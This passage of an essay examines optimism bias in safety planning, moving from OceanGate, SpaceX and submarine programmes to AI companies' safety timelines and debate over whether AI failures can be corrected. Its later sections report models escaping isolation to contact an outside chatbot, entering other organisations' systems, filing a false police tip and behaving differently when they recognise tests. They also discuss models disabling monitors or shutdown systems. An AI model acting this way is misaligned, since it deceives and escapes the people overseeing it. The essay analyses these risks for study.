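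The three investigations explain this behaviour differently. The American transportation board mainly blames inadequate engineering. The Coast Guard also stresses intimidation by a dominant chief executive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks groupthink and confirmation bias probably played a part, and includes "excessive optimism" among the usual signs of groupthink. It also notes that lost safety is harder to measure than savings. Employees also disagreed, and some who were on the final expedition told investigators that safety had been a priority. The warnings and tests are well documented, but how much optimism contributed to the outcome is a matter of interpretation.

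### A founder who could fail three times

Aerossurance also repeats a claim that Rush saw OceanGate as the "SpaceX for the ocean". SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights. In March 2006, a fuel leak started a fire soon after launch. In March 2007, the second rocket reached space, but sloshing fuel made it lose control before orbit. In August 2008, the third rocket's lower stage hit the upper stage after they separated. The fourth rocket reached orbit eight weeks later.

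SpaceX could learn from its failures. On the third flight, the first-stage engine kept producing thrust briefly after shutdown, and engineers fixed this mainly by waiting slightly longer before separating the stages. None of the four rockets carried people. The company's founder, Elon Musk, lost a great deal of money and several customers lost satellites, but everyone who understood the fault was still there to correct it.

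Musk has said that he began SpaceX with enough money for three launches, and the company had to scrape together the money for a fourth. Without the fourth launch, SpaceX would probably be one of the failed start-ups that few people remember.

It is also unclear how optimistic Musk was. SpaceX planned to launch in about 2004 and was two years late, which looks like the planning fallacy. But Musk has said he originally put the company's chance of success at about 10 percent. He said this after it had succeeded, when a low estimate makes the achievement more impressive. If his memory is accurate, though, he worked extremely hard on a venture he expected to fail.

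### What accident reports leave out

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was predictable. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Some participants first read which outcome had supposedly occurred. They judged that outcome more likely than other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

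Accident investigators always know the outcome. The Coast Guard wrote that the threat of an implosion had grown "to almost a certainty" while Titan remained in service. The Canadian board's laboratory was less certain after measuring offcuts from the hull. It calculated that a cylinder as strong as the best sample should have survived, while one as weak as the worst could have used more than 82 percent of its fatigue life before the last dive. Nobody could have predicted from either result that the hull would fail that day, but the second was a strong reason to stop diving.

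Near misses seldom lead to a report of several hundred pages. The Canadian board lists four incidents involving other submersibles at the Titanic. In 1995, for example, a Russian submersible did not have enough battery power to return to the surface. It rose only 25 metres on each of its first two attempts and succeeded on the third. The board warns that its list is probably incomplete, because operators do not always report incidents.

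Studying only accidents can make ignored warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose engineers object before 100 of 1,000 launches. Ten of those 100 launches fail, and so do ten of the other 900. An investigator who studies the 20 accidents will find an ignored warning in half of them, yet 90 of the 100 objections came before successful launches. The objections were still worth hearing, because 10 percent of the launches that engineers objected to failed, compared with about 1 percent of the others. If a delay costs much less than a hundredth of what an accident costs, managers should wait every time engineers object. If a delay costs a fifth as much as an accident, they should usually go ahead. Accident reports alone do not contain the numbers for this calculation, since nobody counts the objections made before successful launches.

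Accident reports can show how optimism leads to a disaster, but not how often it does. Many chief executives have probably dismissed experts as confidently as OceanGate's Stockton Rush did and built something that worked.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Some ambitious programmes have checked for possible disasters in advance. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602, 1946), a Los Alamos laboratory report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, gives the full argument.

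Such a fire could spread only if fusing nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately assumed a very high rate. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called a safety factor, was about 1.6 at its lowest. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce the temperatures at which it fell that low. They concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

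NASA's officials also spoke of a safety factor, but they derived theirs from past damage that they did not understand. When the physicists calculated theirs, they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could about what they did not know, so their reassuring answer deserved more trust.

The case for this method has two weaknesses. The report is dated a year after the first nuclear test in July 1945, so the decision to go ahead rested on earlier and less complete calculations. Careful physicists at the same laboratory also made a serious mistake later. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The prediction was wrong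 by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the smallest margin in LA-602. The two calculations are not directly comparable, since the bomb designers were making a best estimate and not assuming the worst. But the error is still a reason to want a larger margin when the safety of the world depends on a single calculation.

Work on the bomb continued at full speed while a few theorists considered whether it might end all life. This shows that an ambitious project can assign some people to investigate a possible catastrophe without everyone else giving up. It shows little about how well people work when they expect a catastrophe, because most of the staff did not know about the question, and the theorists soon believed that the bomb would not end all life.

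### SUBSAFE

The US Navy applied organised pessimism to a much larger workforce. Its submarine Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew then could not surface.

During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers used a new ultrasonic method to check 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. The checks were allowed on condition that they did not delay the submarine, and nobody had arranged for a bad result to change the schedule. About 14 percent of the tested joints were below standard. If the untested joints were similar, Thresher went to sea with around 400 bad joints.

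The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme that December. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. For each of these parts, the shipyard must have records of measurements or tests that another person can verify, and an engineer's confidence does not count as evidence. Without these records, the Navy does not certify the submarine to dive to its full depth. The manager responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among options that an independent technical authority has accepted, and a third group audits the work. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers later said that on the night before Challenger's launch, they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

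The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, and no submarine with full SUBSAFE certification has sunk. At the old rate it would have lost about 21. That comparison overstates the programme's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Only three of the 16 came after the Second World War, and at that rate the Navy would have lost about ten. Better designs and training, rather than SUBSAFE, probably prevented some of these. SUBSAFE also does not prevent every kind of accident. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed, and one sailor died. The hull held, and the crew brought the submarine back to port.

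SUBSAFE is reasonable evidence that people can keep working for decades under rules that assume they have made mistakes. Shipyards kept building submarines, and the Navy kept finding volunteers to serve in them. But shipyard workers have wages and sailors have orders, so neither group depends on hope as the founder of a struggling company might. The programme also requires people to treat each part as unproven until they have evidence, which is different from believing that the submarine will sink. A crew that takes a certified submarine to sea has good grounds for confidence. An engineer who thinks her project will probably fail may still find it hard to keep going, and SUBSAFE provides little evidence about people in her position.

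The programme also works only if the Navy accepts the delays it causes. The Navy postponed part of Scorpion's SUBSAFE work so that the submarine could return to sea sooner, and restricted how deep it could dive in the meantime. Scorpion sank with 99 men aboard. Investigators have never agreed on the cause, so nobody knows whether the postponed work would have saved the submarine.

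## The public record of AI companies' safety timelines

Unlike accident investigators, who write after the outcome is known, AI companies have published safety goals, revisions and a few admissions of failure while the work is still going on, so hindsight has not shaped this record. The record is incomplete because the most important deadlines have not arrived.

A published date can be a forecast or a target. If a company expects to finish by July, finishing in December counts against its forecast. But a company may also set July as a target to make people work faster, while believing it has only a one in four chance of meeting it. If it sets twenty such targets and meets five, its expectations were calibrated. AI companies rarely attach probabilities to their safety targets, so a missed date is seldom enough to show optimism bias.

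### Four years to align superintelligence

The best known safety timeline is OpenAI's. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which makes the deadline July 2027.

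The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to align stronger systems. It first needed a way to train models on work that people find hard to check, for example by having other AI systems help check it. It also planned to search models automatically for bad behaviour, and to train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests would catch them.

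OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and warned that it might not achieve it. It was optimistic because some ideas had done well in preliminary experiments and because researchers could study many of the problems in existing models. These are inside-view reasons, though there were few similar problems to use for comparison.

The goal was at least testable, because OpenAI wrote in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers.

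The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised computing power. The promise was for a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity, which would be only 2 percent of the company's capacity at the end of the four years if the total grew tenfold.

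Seven months remain before the deadline, and other people at OpenAI still work on alignment, so it is too early to say the company has missed its goal, though it does not seem close to meeting it. In November 2026, OpenAI described its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI says there that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. That statement is about today's models, while the 2023 goal concerned much smarter ones. The situation could still change quickly, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which the original plan depended on.

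It is hard to say whether four years was an optimistic estimate. The team never had the resources the estimate assumed, so its fate does not show how hard the problem was. But someone taking the outside view in 2023 would have allowed for the chance that a fast-growing company would lose key people or change its priorities within four years.

### Detecting most problems by 2027

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a target for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models as they work. According to Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, the target was to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop AI's progress but that people can influence the order in which things are built, and he wanted interpretability to come early.

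Amodei set this target because, he wrote, he was "very concerned" about deploying such powerful systems without understanding them better. His concern suggests that he was not simply expecting everything to go well, but it does not show that the date was realistic, since a person can fear a technology and still underestimate how long the remedy will take.

Nobody could easily say whether Anthropic had met the target. "By 2027" might mean the start or end of the year. "Most" is harder to settle, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can plant problems in a test model and count how many their tools find. If the tools find 18 out of 20, they have detected 90 percent of the planted problems, but they might detect a much smaller share of those that arise in ordinary training.

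Interpretability methods have become more useful since 2025. Anthropic (2026) says in its roadmap of safety goals that all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include evidence from interpretability. OpenAI uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as the first stage of its monitoring. Neither company has shown that such tools find most problems.

In February 2026, Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would meet a narrower interpretability goal by October. One reason, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), was that it might not have enough time to apply the techniques to a new model before releasing it. If so, the safety work could be late for each new model even as the methods improve.

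### Safeguards tied to capability levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, mostly set conditions rather than dates. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, left the higher ones for later, and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3.

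A rule like this is a good way to deal with poor forecasts. If the capability arrives early or the safeguard arrives late, the company waits, and nobody has to predict either date. But the rule still depends on the expectation that the safeguards will turn out to be possible and that the company will be willing to wait for them.

The rule worked at level 3. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the level 3 safeguards for the models that needed them, and it credits the policy with prompting this work. The safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. That month, Anthropic also amended the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The change was small on paper, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

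Nine months later the levels above were still largely undefined, and Anthropic (2026) replaced the scheme with version 3 of the policy. The company gave three reasons:

- Capability tests were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
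- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would see the danger and help.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

In each of these, Anthropic admits that an earlier hope was too high. None is quite the planning fallacy, because Anthropic's main mistake was not about how fast its own staff would work. It was closer to the mistake of a founder who builds a good product but misjudges how customers will respond.

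Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes dated goals instead of hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a duty to pause.

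Competition was central to the argument. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Greek Courier (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In that scenario waiting is itself harmful, but this reasoning depends on the company correctly judging how much its restraint would help its rivals.

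In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, lists commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far this amounted to breaking promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommended reversing changes made in version 3. Reviewers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, take a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

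Anthropic's old rule required it to wait if its safeguards were late, so an overly optimistic forecast would have delayed the product. The new rule lets the company go ahead with a model even if a safety goal is delayed. Its safety forecasts therefore matter more, at a time when the company says the tests behind them are ambiguous.

### Goals with dates

The new roadmap is especially useful for studying forecasts because Anthropic keeps the old goals online with their original dates and, for several of them, how confident it was. OpenAI's 2026 statements mostly set conditions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for example, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs on frontier models. It describes full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

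| Statement | Date | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024; no solution yet |
| OpenAI: give the problem 20% of the computing power secured by then | July 2023 | Over four years | The team never received it, according to Fortune's sources |
| Anthropic: have stricter safeguards in place at each capability level | September 2023 | When models reach the level | Done for level 3 in May 2025; hard commitments dropped in February 2026 |
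| Amodei: reliably detect most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Tools in regular use; nobody has shown that they find "most" |
| Anthropic: start one to three ambitious security projects | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Two started by 2 April |
| Anthropic: report on how long to keep customers' data | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Anthropic: policy proposals for governments | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Finished by 8 July |
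| Anthropic: measures to keep its Claude models in line with their written principles | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Largely carried out; goal retired on 19 October |
| Anthropic: find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers do | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Anthropic: inventory and cost analysis for highly isolated research systems | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
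| Anthropic: prototype for checking which model produced an output | April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Finished on time |
| Anthropic: central records of critical AI development, with AI checking them | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| OpenAI: safety documents before further frontier training | September 2026 | No date | Framework in preparation |

Anthropic has closed seven of the goals it set in 2026. It met five of them early or within about a week of the target date, postponed one and then broadly achieved it, and retired one that it had only partly met. That is a much better record than the students' forecasts for their theses, but it is weak evidence of good forecasting, because a company with an even chance of meeting each goal would still meet five or more out of seven 23 percent of the time. Anthropic also grades itself, although staff who see the unredacted roadmap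 could notice if a grade were very generous.

The successes were mostly goals that a company can meet by assigning enough people, such as writing a report or building a prototype. Anthropic was "highly confident" about two of these. It finished one early and announced the other a day after its target date. The most impressive result was on a real research problem, where Anthropic had only moderate confidence. It built an automated system to find ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with outside testers who had competed for bounties. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days each time, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

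The goal closest to alignment has the least clear outcome. Anthropic kept Claude's written principles public and tested its models against them, but did not challenge its own alignment arguments as thoroughly as it had intended. It also tried a new check on its training data, but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That decision may have been sensible, though the check was meant to find serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence that there are no subtler ones. Anthropic has not yet set a replacement goal for alignment.

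These results come mostly from one company, and most of the goals had deadlines within eight months. The public record contains only two long-range targets for understanding or aligning advanced AI, and neither deadline has clearly passed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. A company can hardly miss a target that has no threshold or date, so comparing only published dates makes the vaguest companies look best.

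### Capability arrived sooner than most people expected

Large projects such as railways and software usually finish late, but recent AI progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd had expected models to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had solved 94 percent by September.

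For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. At the far end of that range, progress takes three times as long as the leader said. An error of that size would be serious in a construction schedule, but it was small compared with the errors of people who thought the leaders were exaggerating.

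*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. Their result fits Todd's finding that the most aggressive forecasts were somewhat early.

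Neither scoring exercise provides many independent tests. One surprise can make hundreds of forecasts wrong when they all cover one technology over the same 18 months, and forecasters who were right about this period may have been lucky. Capability forecasts also differ from safety forecasts, because scaling up a method that already works is easier to predict than discovering a new one.

If a dangerous capability comes early and the matching safeguard comes late, the errors add up. A plan with a year to spare has no time left if each date is wrong by six months. The early capability can also delay safeguards further, because a stronger model may need some that nobody planned for, and testing it may take people away from longer projects. Anthropic postponed its work on isolated systems to concentrate on more urgent security improvements. It also doubted that such systems would be feasible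 within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

AI capabilities that arrive early can also help safety. Anthropic's automated tester arrived ahead of schedule partly because automation could do the work so quickly, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. This help is most valuable when the models are already trustworthy, which the safety work is meant to establish.

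Todd's results suggest that the combination of errors is most dangerous among people outside the companies. A legislator who thinks powerful AI is decades away and believes a company's optimistic safety date will see no reason to hurry. Company leaders tend to expect capability slightly too soon, so if they are equally optimistic about safety, the two errors partly cancel. But the record is too short to rule out that they are far more optimistic about safety than about capability.

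Even Anthropic's own dates leave little room for error. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its target date for broadly strengthening security is July 2027.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 when it thought its safeguards were not ready. For two weeks in August it stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. It also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: a security incident in July and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra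 had reached the company's Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

OpenAI reports that these precautions caused great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company did not slow all its work equally, and moved safety and alignment work into the stronger environments first.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model in training had found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause the most serious suspicious activity unless they could rule out a real problem within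 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, the company took about five times as long as planned. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In November, OpenAI set out three stages for its most advanced models, with a safety review before each move to the next:

1. During research, the company trains and tests a model without internet access, and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
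2. Employees then use the model for ordinary work, where it may have access to the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI tests its alignment first, because isolation no longer provides the main protection.
3. The company releases the model to the public after further tests, including outside tests for its most capable models. It continues to look for misuse and misbehaviour afterwards.

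A separate decision in September may be the better sign of correction. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, describes the delay as a test of how the company is governed. OpenAI had announced plans, spent money and faced strong competitors, but it still stopped a release because of a bad result, which NASA's managers did not do before Challenger.

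OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. The model may have been safer, or the company may have found reasons to accept results it would have rejected in September. OpenAI's published tests give outsiders some evidence on this, but not everything the decision-makers knew.

The pauses in August and September came after safeguards had failed, so they are evidence that OpenAI can learn from a recoverable mistake, but not that it can estimate in advance when a safeguard will be ready. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Even if he is right, one could still want the next pause to come before an incident.

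Some employees doubt that the correction has gone far enough. In November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its stricter requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Axios did not say how many employees held each view, so its report doesn't show what the typical employee thinks. But the report is evidence against the strongest version of Dickens's claim about AI companies, because some pessimists have stayed and still speak up, though they may have no power over releases.

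### Why targets change

Optimism bias is only one reason why a company might miss or abandon a safety target, and it is hard to separate from the others. A company could have misstated its expectations on purpose, as promoters of some large projects do. OpenAI also used the Superalignment announcement to recruit researchers, telling them that the problem was tractable. A team that gave itself a one in ten chance of success would probably have attracted fewer people. But OpenAI also warned of human extinction on the same page and admitted that it had no solution, which suggests that it was not trying to reassure the public.

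If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI's failure to provide promised computing power explains the end of its Superalignment team better than a hopeful forecast does. But a company that promises resources is also predicting its own behavior, and that prediction is wrong if it then uses the resources for something else. Founders who expect next year's product launch to leave next year's safety budget intact may be making the same mistake.

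Competition is the explanation the companies give most openly. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause, coordinated with rival laboratories. A company that only wanted an excuse to continue would have little reason to propose a pause, though it would also lose little by proposing one its rivals would probably refuse. Siddiqui notes that OpenAI was short of computing power that week and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so safety may not have been its only reason to consider slowing down.

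Competition does not fully excuse a broken commitment. OpenAI and Google were already racing to develop AI when Anthropic wrote its policy in September 2023. If the promise depended on rivals behaving well, Anthropic could have said so in the first version. The commitment seems to have failed more because Anthropic was optimistic about how the industry would develop than because the facts suddenly changed.

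A company that learns that one security project matters more than another should move people to it, even if a deadline slips. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending Anthropic's revision, argues that people should judge each change on its merits and not assume that changing a policy is bad. Its author also admits that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first design had he expected revisions to be so hard. Judging changes this way would be fair if outsiders could see the merits, but they usually see only the new policy and the company's account of why it is better, so some suspicion is justified.

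If companies were honestly correcting random errors, they should tighten their safety requirements about as often as they loosen them. Anthropic's record is mixed. It doubled the time allowed between capability evaluations from three months to six after finishing one three days late, stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, and then dropped its hard commitments before reaching the higher levels. It has also added goals for the physical security of its data centres and let an independent trust request outside reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI's changes in 2026 mostly made its rules stricter, after an incident that had embarrassed it.

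Anthropic tended to loosen a requirement when it was about to become difficult to meet. A company biased toward optimism would follow this pattern, because it would expect safeguards to be easy and discover the difficulty only as the deadline approached. A cynical company that never intended to meet the requirement would also follow it, as would a sensible one that learned more as the deadline got closer. The public documents are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because all three companies would publish much the same announcement.

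A company could help by privately recording how likely its staff thought each safety target was to be met, then releasing the figures later. Anthropic already describes its confidence as "high" or "moderate". If it used percentages instead, and kept goals in the record after changing them, outsiders could start to check its calibration after a few dozen results. They have seven results so far, and none establishes how long it takes to align a system smarter than the people testing it.

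## Experts on whether AI failures can be corrected, and what follows for safety schedules

Delay in developing a safety method does limited harm if people can withdraw the AI system, repair it and try again, but it could be ruinous if the first serious failure prevents this. Experts disagree about which case applies to superintelligence, and they disagree in part about what counts as one attempt.

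### Many retries within a single attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humanity will get only one attempt at artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that a project can allow many small retries and still be a single attempt as a whole. The founders of a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times, but they cannot launch the same company again once their money runs out.

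His first example is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in 1976. Nobody could repair it in person, so its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

An AI company that plans to correct a misbehaving model has the same weakness if the failure affects the tools needed for the correction. The company might rely on monitoring software to notice the problem and a shutdown system to stop the model. If the model can disable either, a mistake the company could have fixed may become permanent.

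NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but tests on Earth could not fully reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky concludes that earlier experience can help a great deal and still not be enough. He argues that researchers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then apply what they learn to systems strong enough to do so. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

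Yudkowsky chose examples of failure, but one of them, Viking 1, was also a success. It was NASA's first landing on Mars, worked the first time, and ran for six years, although NASA had designed it to last 90 days. The loss of Mars Observer was not ruinous either, since NASA launched another Mars orbiter three years later. Yudkowsky accepts that careful engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but he thinks they do so by attempting only projects that should work according to well-understood science. He thinks nobody understands AI well enough to do the same. His examples show that people cannot always correct a failure even when they can send corrections, but the examples are much weaker evidence of how likely a failure is.

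### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in 2022 to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of blurring this with the much stronger claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. Yudkowsky rejects the stronger claim in the new essay, but does little to establish how much people can learn. Sam Marks, who had made a similar criticism, wrote in the discussion below the essay that he still expects work on weaker systems to reduce the risk substantially.

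In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguished between a try being critical and being a first. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the extent that it differs from everything people have tested before. Realistic tests can make a try less of a first, and extra layers of protection can make it less critical.

Kokotajlo gave one such try about a two-thirds chance of success, even allowing for the usual optimism, if nothing else made it harder. But he expects several tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If each has an independent two-thirds chance, two tries both succeed 44 percent of the time, and five all succeed 13 percent of the time. If practice on weaker systems raised each chance to 90 percent, all five would succeed 59 percent of the time, which is a large improvement but still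 leaves a large risk. The tries are probably not independent, though. If the same unknown fact about AI decides them all, success on the first would make success on the rest much more likely.

Engineers may learn less from testing AI than from testing rockets, because AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly do this, and that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

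In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that there will be a sharp jump from systems weak enough to study safely to the first ones that could do irreversible harm. If abilities grow in small steps, each generation's failures should be only slightly worse than the last, and people can improve their methods as they go. Yudkowsky answers that a gradual process can still be too fast. The German army took days to cross the Ardennes forest in 1940, but France had no time to extend its fortifications. So even if Kraus is right about small steps, how quickly people notice a failure and respond still matters.

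### Failures in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence that at least some serious AI failures come in a mild form first. During tests and internal use, models from the leading AI companies entered, or tried to enter, computer systems belonging to other companies and to governments. Pistillo and colleagues class these incidents as bounded loss of control, meaning that people could still contain the damage. The companies disclosed the failures and tightened their isolation and monitoring, which is how learning from weaker systems is supposed to work.

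But the companies found some of them late. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that a model had submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay did little harm because officers treated the tip as spam. A company that took two months to notice a model copying itself to outside computers might no longer be able to remove every copy.

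The failures also show how a test can go wrong. Anthropic reported in September that it had told its models they were in a simulation but had accidentally connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined, so these failures were probably easier to detect than the ones that worry Yudkowsky most, and nobody knows how many others the companies have missed.

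People now check only a tiny part of what AI systems do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity each week and people review about 50 of them. Other AI systems do most of the checking. If they share the faults of the models they monitor, the company could lose its means of correcting failures just when it needs them.

### Using AI to align later AI

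Many optimists expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how this might work. Developers would first train a system that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert a year. They would then ask it to build a successor they could trust with two-year tasks, and repeat the process so that no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

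The essay's author imagines running 10,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher at ten times human speed. In three months, the copies would do 25,000 researcher-years of work. But no single line of thought would advance by more than two and a half years, which matters if each discovery depends on the one before. The author acknowledges this objection and suggests that the AI systems could help arrange a short pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise argues that even if AI does all the alignment work, the amount of time it has still matters.

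Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. The essay suggests that many copies of a less capable system might be enough. Comments on the essay also object that the plan is circular, because developers must already know how to make the first system trustworthy. That is partly right, though building a reliable research assistant may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. The essay does not claim that the plan will work, only that nobody can justify Yudkowsky's confidence that it will fail.

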